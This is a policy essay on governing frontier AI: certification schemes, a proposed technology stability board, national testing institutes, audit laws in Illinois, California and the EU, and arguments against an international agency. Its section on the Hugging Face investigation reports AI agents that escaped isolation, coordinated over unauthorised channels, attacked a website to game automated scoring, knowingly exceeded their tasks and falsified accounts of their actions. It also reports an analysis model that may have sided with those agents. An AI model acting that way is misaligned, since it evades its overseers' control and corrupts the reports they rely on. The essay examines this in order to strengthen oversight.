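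Hospitals in member states can no longer buy devices designed with the company's software. If B had been selling $2 billion of such goods to members each year, and a competent regulator would cost $50 million, B's exporters would have a strong reason to demand a better regulator from their government. B hires the staff, the auditors return to check a new batch of files, and trade resumes without the organisation having to examine a model itself.

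Something like this happened to Thailand in 2015, when the aviation organisation's auditors found serious faults in how the Thai authority certified airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand created a new authority and re-examined its airlines, and the organisation withdrew its warning in 2017.

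But officials can turn away an aeroplane far more easily than they can trace software. A customs officer cannot tell which model helped to design a pacemaker, so members would have to trust companies' paperwork. Like Belfield's chip agreement, certification would also put little pressure on the largest suppliers, because other members would have to give up models that many of their own firms use. Certification would be most useful for stopping developers from moving to countries with weak rules.

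The proposal depends on members agreeing on minimum standards, which is one reason gradualists want scientific work to come first. It also covers only civilian AI, so a state that had lost its certificate could regain it while its army trained a more dangerous model.

### Canada's technology stability board

Canada's government wants a "technology stability board" for AI, modelled on the Financial Stability Board. G20 leaders set up the financial board in 2009, after the banking crisis, without signing a treaty. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and market regulators from 24 countries and territories, along with EU institutions and international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The members decide by consensus and take on no legal obligations under the board's charter. The Bank for International Settlements, which belongs to the world's central banks, hosts the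 board's small secretariat in Basel and covers most of the cost.

Its work on very large banks shows how it operates. The members first agreed how to identify banks whose collapse could bring down others, and since 2011 they have published a list of them every year. In 2015 they agreed that these banks should be able to absorb heavy losses without a public rescue. From 2019 the banks needed shares and long-term debt worth at least 16 percent of their assets, weighted by risk, and from 2022 at least 18 percent. National regulators wrote these requirements into their own rules, and the board then tracked and published each country's progress.

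A member that ignored the agreement would face no fine, but its officials would have to explain themselves to counterparts whose help they need, and foreign regulators could treat its banks more strictly. This pressure works fairly well while markets are calm. When Credit Suisse was failing in 2023, however, the Swiss authorities set aside the prepared plan for winding it up and arranged a sale to its rival UBS with public support.

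Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018, said in mid-September 2026 that it would make sense to create something similar for AI. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 counterparts on 22 September and said the new board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do.

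The financial board never examines banks itself, because national supervisors do so under national law. An AI board that tested models itself would need laboratories, staff and access to unreleased models, which would make it closer to an inspection agency than its name suggests. Leaving testing to members would make the board much easier to set up, but it would then depend on every member having a competent national regulator, and many lack one for AI.

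In their remarks, Carney and Solomon did not specify the board's members, budget or powers. At the G7 summit in June, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted cooperation on chip trade that excluded China, while Altman asked for an international forum with shared testing standards. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI could affect financial stability. Some of the officials who would staff a stability board are therefore already working on the subject.

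A board limited to the G7 would be quicker to create but would leave out China. The G7 also left China out when it set up the Financial Stability Board's predecessor in 1999, and China joined only ten years later, after the global financial crisis. Britain could try to include China from the start through its G20 presidency. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes the presidency as a chance to lead on global guardrails, provided that the United States and China take part.

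European support for the board is growing, at least outside government. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to back it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU is also renewing its push for a global AI pact, hoping that Trump's midterm losses will make agreement more likely.

On 3 December, Solomon told reporters in Ottawa that the board had become more urgent and that Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly". When asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical, he did not answer directly and said only that Canada was working with its allies (Global News, 2026). The board remains a proposal, though a prime minister supports it. Solomon also announced $2 million that day for cybersecurity research at the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

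### The network of national institutes

Several governments already test AI models together through a network of national institutes. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then, Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States had turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

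The network's new name suggests a narrower purpose, but renaming also helped it survive a change of American government that could easily have ended it. The United States was still a member when the network adopted the name. An organisation with the power to impose rules would have had much more trouble surviving that change of government.

Each government pays for its own institute, and the network cannot give anyone orders. Each member has to secure access to unreleased models in its own jurisdiction. The British institute has relied on voluntary agreements with companies. The European Commission has legal powers under the AI Act, and Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents.

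The joint tests are mainly exercises in measurement. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, which Meta had released for anyone to download, on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. Members later examined how well models' safeguards worked in languages other than English. In 2025 they tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

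This sounds dull, but no treaty could use a capability threshold without it. Imagine that Model K has a 20 percent chance of breaking into a test network on any one attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 percent. If another institute allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, it should find:

1 − (1 − 0.2)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.89

The same model would then score 20 percent in one country and 89 percent in another. If states had agreed to meet whenever a model reached 50 percent, they would immediately argue about whether this model had. Technicians in the network can settle such questions before a particular company's product is at stake.

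China is not among the network's founding members, but several Chinese research institutions work together in a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in 2025. Testers in the two groups could agree on methods without showing each other any models, which may be the easiest useful step in any of the designs.

### China's proposed organisation

China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced it in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered to host its headquarters there. The plan focused on sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries, coordinating national policies and developing common standards. When Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn, it still had no agreed members, budget or powers to check anyone.

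A Chinese-led organisation has a clear appeal to poorer countries. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel, China urged it to make capacity-building a core issue, and a group of developing countries asked for a fair part in governing AI. Western plans for oversight usually offer these countries much less than the IAEA did when it promised help with nuclear power. But if a Chinese-led organisation existed alongside an American-led coalition, each power would have a forum in which the other had little say. States could choose the less strict standards, and neither body would help either power to check the other.

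### When a full agency might become necessary

The UN considered a full agency before it created the scientific panel. Its High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of 39 experts, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report recommended the panel, the Global Dialogue, an exchange on standards, help for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an agency at that time.

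The experts left open the possibility that states might need a stronger institution, with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Their possible warning signs included the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to their makers, and signs of superintelligence. They also recognised that a response might come too late if states waited for a threat to appear.

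By late 2026 there is a good case that the first of those signs has appeared. The scientific panel found that stopping the Hugging Face incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents even today. Gradualists who accepted the advisory body's reasoning in 2024 can therefore no longer treat inspection as a distant question. States are still not obliged to create an agency, because the advisory body set no deadline and had no power over them.

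### Would weak bodies take the place of strong ones?

Critics worry that governments will create weak oversight bodies and then stop. A president who opposes inspections could point to a seat on the stability board as proof of taking AI seriously. The same few experts would sit on every panel, which would leave them less time to design anything stronger. Companies that had adapted to a mild system would defend it against a stricter one.

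World trade is an uncomfortable example. After the Second World War, governments planned an International Trade Organization and settled for a provisional agreement on tariffs in the meantime. The US Congress never approved the organisation, and the provisional agreement lasted 47 years, until members founded the World Trade Organization in 1995. Under the new system, a losing state could not block a ruling on its own.

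Gradualists can draw the opposite lesson. The tariff agreement did not cause the stronger organisation to fail, since that organisation lacked the votes in Washington anyway, and decades of cooperation made it easier to found a better one. In AI, too, there has been no strong body that states were ready to join instead of a weak one. The panel's brief and the Call for Control came out on the same day, and Guterres welcomed both, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. So far, the scientific body seems to be increasing demand for something stronger.

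This is a fair reply, but states may not have 47 years to act on AI, as they did on trade. Gradualists would do better to write the next step into each body from the beginning. A stability board's founding document could require members to meet within 30 days and vote on trial inspections if, say, AI agents escaped their developer's control again or a model began to run AI research without people. States could still vote no, but they would have to do so openly and after seeing the evidence. They could make a similar change to the scientific panel during the General Assembly's 2027–28 session, when they may decide whether the panel should continue.

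A stability board is also more likely than the network or the panel to become a substitute for an inspection agency, because leaders would see the board as their answer to the same problem. The network and the panel are doing work that an inspection agency could later use, since it would need agreed tests and a trusted account of the science.

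## The case for independent auditors under national law

Advocates of auditing think oversight can begin without a stability board or an inspection agency, because the few companies that matter already have to obey national law. A legislature doesn't need any other state's agreement to order them to admit auditors.

Auditing under national law is also faster to set up than international inspection. The Illinois legislature passed a bill on compulsory audits at the end of May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 7 July. The first compulsory audits will not take place until 2028, so auditors can start immediately only where companies invite them. Even so, the wait until 2028 is much shorter than the thirteen years the IAEA's model agreement on inspections took.

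National auditors may also be easier to trust with secrets. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the hackers they hire to test their defences. An AI auditor could sign the same kind of confidentiality contract, and a local court could enforce it. A company has more to fear from an international inspector who later goes home to a rival state. Private audit firms can also match the salaries that drew staff away from the regulator in the Country B example.

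### Four designs

Advocates have proposed four main designs, which give the audited company different amounts of control over its auditor.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private regulators | The company, from those the government has licensed | The company | The company can switch to a licensed competitor; the government can withdraw a licence |
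| Graded audits | The company, ideally from accredited auditors | Usually the company | The company, when the contract ends; an accreditation body could also bar the auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | The company, or the evaluator's own donors | The company, by ending access |
| Government testers | The government | Taxpayers | The government, though a company can withhold its model where testing is voluntary |

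The first design comes from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The government sets goals and licenses several private regulators, which compete for AI companies' business on price and method but must all meet those goals. Suppose the government decides that models like K must refuse at least 999 of every 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack. One licensed regulator employs 60 people to check this by hand and charges $20 million a year. Another has written software that checks continuously, and charges $5 million. K's maker hires the cheaper one. Officials then test K themselves, find that it refuses only 990 requests in 1,000, and withdraw the regulator's licence.

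This should work well where failures are common enough to count. It works badly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because officials cannot wait for one before judging the regulators. They would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes expertise that the design is meant to make unnecessary. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023, since updated), Hadfield and Clark accept that such markets will not suit every circumstance. They also note that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a regulatory market in AI testing companies in 2024, after long wanting to leave AI regulation to the industry.

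Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels, according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge a particular system. At level 2, the near-term goal for leading developers, they see more internal information and examine risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out deception by the company about anything important. A finding at any level would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, possibly within days.

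The scale is useful because "audited" could otherwise mean almost anything. It also shows how much is missing, because nobody yet knows how to do an audit that would reliably expose a hidden model, such as the second one in the example of K.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may appear while a company uses a model internally, and others depend on how well the company monitors its models. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the incident supports its argument, since the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

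Government testers do not depend on the company for their wages, and they may know things about foreign hackers that no private firm could learn. In June 2026, Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the US government and some infrastructure operators access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The framework for these reviews is confidential. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, a coalition urged Trump to release it. The request is reasonable, because outsiders cannot judge a secret test. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign competitors also has reasons to overlook a problem.

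### What the law requires

Illinois has gone further than any other American state. The audit rule in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a guide to the Act by Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments.

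Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Since $3 million is 0.6 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers, publication may put more pressure on companies than the fines do. The auditor also checks each company against a safety framework the company wrote itself, so a developer could pass by keeping weak promises.

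Legislators also amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about who may act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect trade secrets, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. Legislators need such advice because few people outside the industry know how its systems work, but taking it meant that a company that will be audited helped decide what the audits involve.

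On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. SB 813 creates what its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations. The state must certify these organisations by January 2028, according to McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency, as CIO Dive reports. These laws let the state decide who qualifies as an auditor, but they give it much less power over developers, because a company that fears a bad verdict need not ask for an audit.

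The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Article 92 allows the Commission to demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, though the Act does not require developers to hire an outside auditor. The Commission can then order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

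The AI Act is the only instrument described here that lets officials send an evaluator of their choosing to examine an unwilling company's model. It also binds American companies that sell in Europe. But the Act does not cover models used only for military purposes, and it probably gives the Commission much less power over a model that a company keeps for its own research.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, is a single page of voluntary promises. Each company says it will set up internal controls and a team to check them, use an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive their reports, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and the text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed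 by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. If an audit finds a problem, the company's own board is responsible for making sure the company fixes it.

The accord now has deadlines. On 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But a company could meet both deadlines and still give its auditor very little access.

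### The Hugging Face investigation

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much outside investigators can learn when a company invites them. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated. After the agents got out, OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. The three investigators reported on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

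OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. It first gave them about 285 records it had selected of individual agents' actions and reasoning. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

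The investigators learned in those six days that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scoring. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their task and took part anyway. In about 7 percent of the records, agents had falsified small parts of the account of what they did.

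OpenAI allowed the investigators to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. According to the company, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and broke further into its own systems after 13 July, but both episodes were out of scope. The seven agreed questions also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs would be enough.

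The investigators could not run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had also shut off from its own researchers. They could ask for data but could not search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important had been removed without a note.

In July, METR had said that a thorough investigation would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. OpenAI largely met the conditions on records and interviews. It let the investigators run GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that accounted for about 5 percent of the agents, but gave them no way to search the training data.

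The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They found that it made errors and often took the side of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry had affected some decisions during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and the report does not read like a favour to OpenAI. But an evaluator that takes no money can still depend on companies for its next invitation, and so face the same pressure that Brundage and colleagues describe for auditors who hope to have their contracts renewed.

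National law could remove much of this pressure. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can subpoena records and testimony, so it does not need an airline's goodwill. None of the American instruments described above creates such an investigator for AI. The nearest thing so far is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, he cites the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. The state's lawyers can seek internal documents and question employees under oath. But a lawsuit takes years, and the company will defend itself rather than help explain what went wrong.

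### Auditing before and after Enron

Accountants faced a stronger version of this conflict of interest a generation ago. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in December 2001. At the time, American accounting firms mostly supervised one another through peer review. Deloitte, a competitor, had just reviewed Andersen's auditing and given it a clean report.

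Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required independent board members, rather than managers, to hire and pay the auditors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

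The company still pays its auditor under this system, and the results have been mixed. In 2023, the PCAOB's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, although they choose many of the riskier ones. Lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect have also leaked, and in 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million fine, partly for using them.

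So the reforms gave outsiders a way to find out how unreliable audits were, though they did not make audits reliable. AI auditing has no equivalent yet. If an auditor of frontier AI does careless work in 2027, other researchers may criticise it, but no official body will be responsible for inspecting its files.

### What the companies have delivered since September

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in keeping the promises both made in September 2026. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. METR has laptops, office space and the right to publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to leave out certain kinds of information, such as sensitive customer data, but METR can say publicly when this happens. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*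 reports that METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, in the lowest, needs permission to publish.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams backed by decades of practice, while METR has sent six people. He predicts in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for the state, and the bank cannot make them leave.

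Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture looks much worse. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. American securities rules forbid an accounting firm from auditing a company with which it has that kind of business relationship. Accenture may do honest work, but Andersen's consulting business is a reason to be wary of the arrangement.

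OpenAI's arrangements give outsiders less freedom. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no fee, and it will report publicly which of its requests for further access OpenAI granted or refused. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under that rule, the public would have learned little about the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The safety committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings.

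According to Mowshowitz, Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. METR's terms are better in one respect, since it will set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

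Auditors may learn little from employees who are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they lost their jobs over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on handling sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak up, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but that would matter less if the law protected employees who speak to auditors.

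It is too early to judge the programme by its findings. Transluce's stay began only in early December, and Apollo's will run until about mid-March 2027.

### Where a national auditor has to stop

A country can sometimes use its own law to gain access for its inspectors in a rival state. For more than a decade, China did not let the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, fully inspect the Chinese firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. In 2020, Congress threatened to remove those companies from the exchanges, and two years later China allowed American inspectors to examine the audit firms' files in Hong Kong. A government could similarly threaten to close its market to foreign AI developers that refuse an audit.

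But China gave way because its companies wanted American investors. A laboratory that sells only at home, or works only for the army, would have no such reason to let auditors in. American audits would also do little to reassure China, since the companies choose the auditors and can remove the most sensitive findings.

A classified programme is out of reach even in the auditor's own country. The attorney general of Illinois cannot demand secret files from the Pentagon. The federal government could give auditors security clearances and let them inspect a military model, but they could report only to its officials. A rival that suspected the United States of secretly training a more capable system would still have to rely on the US government's assurances, however thorough the audits of Google and Anthropic had been.

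## The case against a standing international body

Opponents of a standing international body think it would do more harm than the gap in oversight it is meant to close, while supporters of inspection see the secrecy of a rival's military programme as a reason to build one. Some opponents say that only national governments should regulate AI. Others argue that nobody yet understands the technology well enough to write lasting rules, that the leading companies would shape any rules to suit themselves, or that a body strong enough to stop AI development would itself be dangerous. A person can accept one of these arguments without the others, and most apply only to a body with strong powers.

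### Sovereignty

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He promised to encourage the technology and have the Department of Justice watch it, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He also likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, as Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports. That comparison does little to support his case, since some of the AI warnings come from the heads of the American companies that build it. But a state can still object to international control on grounds of sovereignty, even if AI is dangerous.

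Michael Kratsios made the argument more carefully at the Security Council the next day. France had called the meeting, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. Kratsios said that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* also quotes him as saying, "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator."

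This position has a democratic basis, since voters can replace members of Congress who regulate AI badly but cannot vote out the director of an international agency. It also predates the incidents of summer 2026. Kratsios told the Council much the same in September 2025, according to Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. In February 2026 he warned in India against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralised control", as The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports.

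China's ambassador, Fu Cong, answered at the September meeting by accusing "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through a technological monopoly. He objected that exclusive technology clubs force other countries to take sides, and said they would endanger everyone's security by splitting technical standards. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he wanted countries to cooperate on open-source AI and called the technology "a shared asset for all humanity". These remarks were mainly an attack on American-led coalitions, but Fu also made a sovereignty claim. According to 24 Chasa's *Китай призова за развитие на изкуствения интелект в полза на човечеството*, he said every state may choose its AI products according to its needs and market principles. He was thus defending the right to buy AI from China, whereas Kratsios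 was defending the right to regulate it alone.

The best reply to Kratsios is an incident that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described to reporters in New York while the Council was meeting. He said an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and opened files that were not public, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australian voters can replace Albanese, but they have no say over how an American company tests its agents. If each country regulates only for its own people, nobody is accountable to the foreigners harmed by a mistake.

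A state can also use its sovereignty to accept inspection. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and lets international inspectors into its chemical plants. But Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar clause for AI could exempt the laboratories that worry other states most.

The accountability problem mostly concerns bodies that give orders to companies. An agency that only inspects and reports leaves the decisions to governments, which answer to their voters. The practical obstacle is harder to remove, because no other state can make the United States join.

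### Prematurity

Kratsios also told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." The British scholar David Collingridge had described a more careful version of this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. An international motor agency founded at that time might have spent decades working on the wrong problem.

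When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, its draft sorted AI systems by intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out the following year, and legislators had to add such rules before passing the Act. The final Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A rule based on the size of training runs does not catch a change that cheap. The EU can amend its own law, but a bad threshold could remain in a treaty with 150 members for much longer.

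Collingridge's dilemma only partly supports the opponents, though, because it also warns against waiting. How much harm waiting would do depends on how soon the next systems arrive. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily reverse once they had learned more. Treaties can allow for this. Under the Montreal Protocol, members may vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on gases already covered, and the new limits bind all members without another round of ratification. The argument that it is too early for a treaty is therefore a good reason to keep FLOP figures out of the main text, but a weaker reason to have no treaty.

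Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more fundamental objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They would therefore prioritise resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over limits on who may develop powerful models.

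Model K, the model in the earlier example, can find flaws in power-station software. A policy of control would stop companies from training models like K, or restrict K to a few users. Under a policy of resilience, power companies would use K to find and repair flaws in their own software, separate their control systems from the internet and practise running plants by hand.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that controlling who has advanced AI models is a brittle defense. The cost of building a model with any given capabilities keeps falling, so someone outside the controlled group will eventually have one. Defenders who have relied on control until then will be unprepared. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. An email written for a salesman might be identical to one written for a fraudster, so it makes more sense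 to stop the fraud at the victim's mail filter or bank.

The Hugging Face break-in offers some evidence for both sides. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that the company had used AI to defend itself. It chose a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express. That fits the case for resilience fairly well. But the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them, and control of development is meant to prevent such failures.

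The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that resilience works only against harm that society can recover from. A bank can refund a fraud victim, but a vaccine against an engineered virus may take months to produce, and nobody knows what recovering from a permanent loss of control would involve. Their argument also depends heavily on their forecast that change will be slow. If models begin to run AI research without people, defenders might not have decades, or even years, to adapt.

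Even a good inspection agency would sometimes miss something, so there is a strong case for states to spend on defence whatever else they do. That does not rule out an international body. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect better evidence about how people use AI and where it fails, and an international incident register could help with that.

### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to control the body that regulates it. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised this danger in September 2026 after Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government to loosen antitrust rules so companies could work together on safety. Gomez said a few Silicon Valley companies were "trying to pull up the ladder behind them", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). The French finance minister, Roland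 Lescure, similarly said the calls for a slowdown came from the companies in first place, which would stay there if everyone behind them slowed down.

This could happen even if the leaders acted in good faith. Suppose the rules cost each developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 percent. Any regulator would also need the leaders' advice, as the Illinois legislators did. American aviation shows how far this can go. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly the main domestic routes, and it did not admit a single new major carrier.

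Rules can exempt small developers, as the Illinois audit law does. Gomez's complaint was about companies coordinating among themselves, which a public body might prevent. He has called for an approach that includes many more groups and deals with today's technology, so he does not seem to reject rules altogether. Cohere also competes with the companies he criticises and has its own reasons to want rules that suit smaller firms. But regulators would still depend on the leading companies' expertise, and an international body would probably depend on it even more, because many of its members would have no experts of their own.

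The same worry is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A limit on releasing them would leave most countries renting AI from a few foreign companies. According to a count cited by Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cloud companies offer AI chips at 49 locations in China and the United States combined, and at 52 in the rest of the world. A country without its own large data centres can still download a smaller open model and adapt it to local needs. Gomes argues that if governments take this option away, users will turn to smuggled chips, unmonitored software and suppliers beyond regulators' reach.

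His evidence for that last claim is indirect. It includes a ring that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. These cases show that people evade chip controls and office rules about chatbots, but not what would happen if a few of the most capable models stayed closed.

Releasing a dangerous open model is also irreversible. Gomes accepts that the benefits and risks of open models come from the same feature, and he proposes an international institution somewhat like the IAEA, combined with checks built into the chips. The concentration argument therefore counts against a body that only imposes bans. If such a body restricted open models, it would owe poorer countries some other dependable access to AI. Promises of "benefit sharing" have so far been vague about what those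 countries would get.

### Abuse

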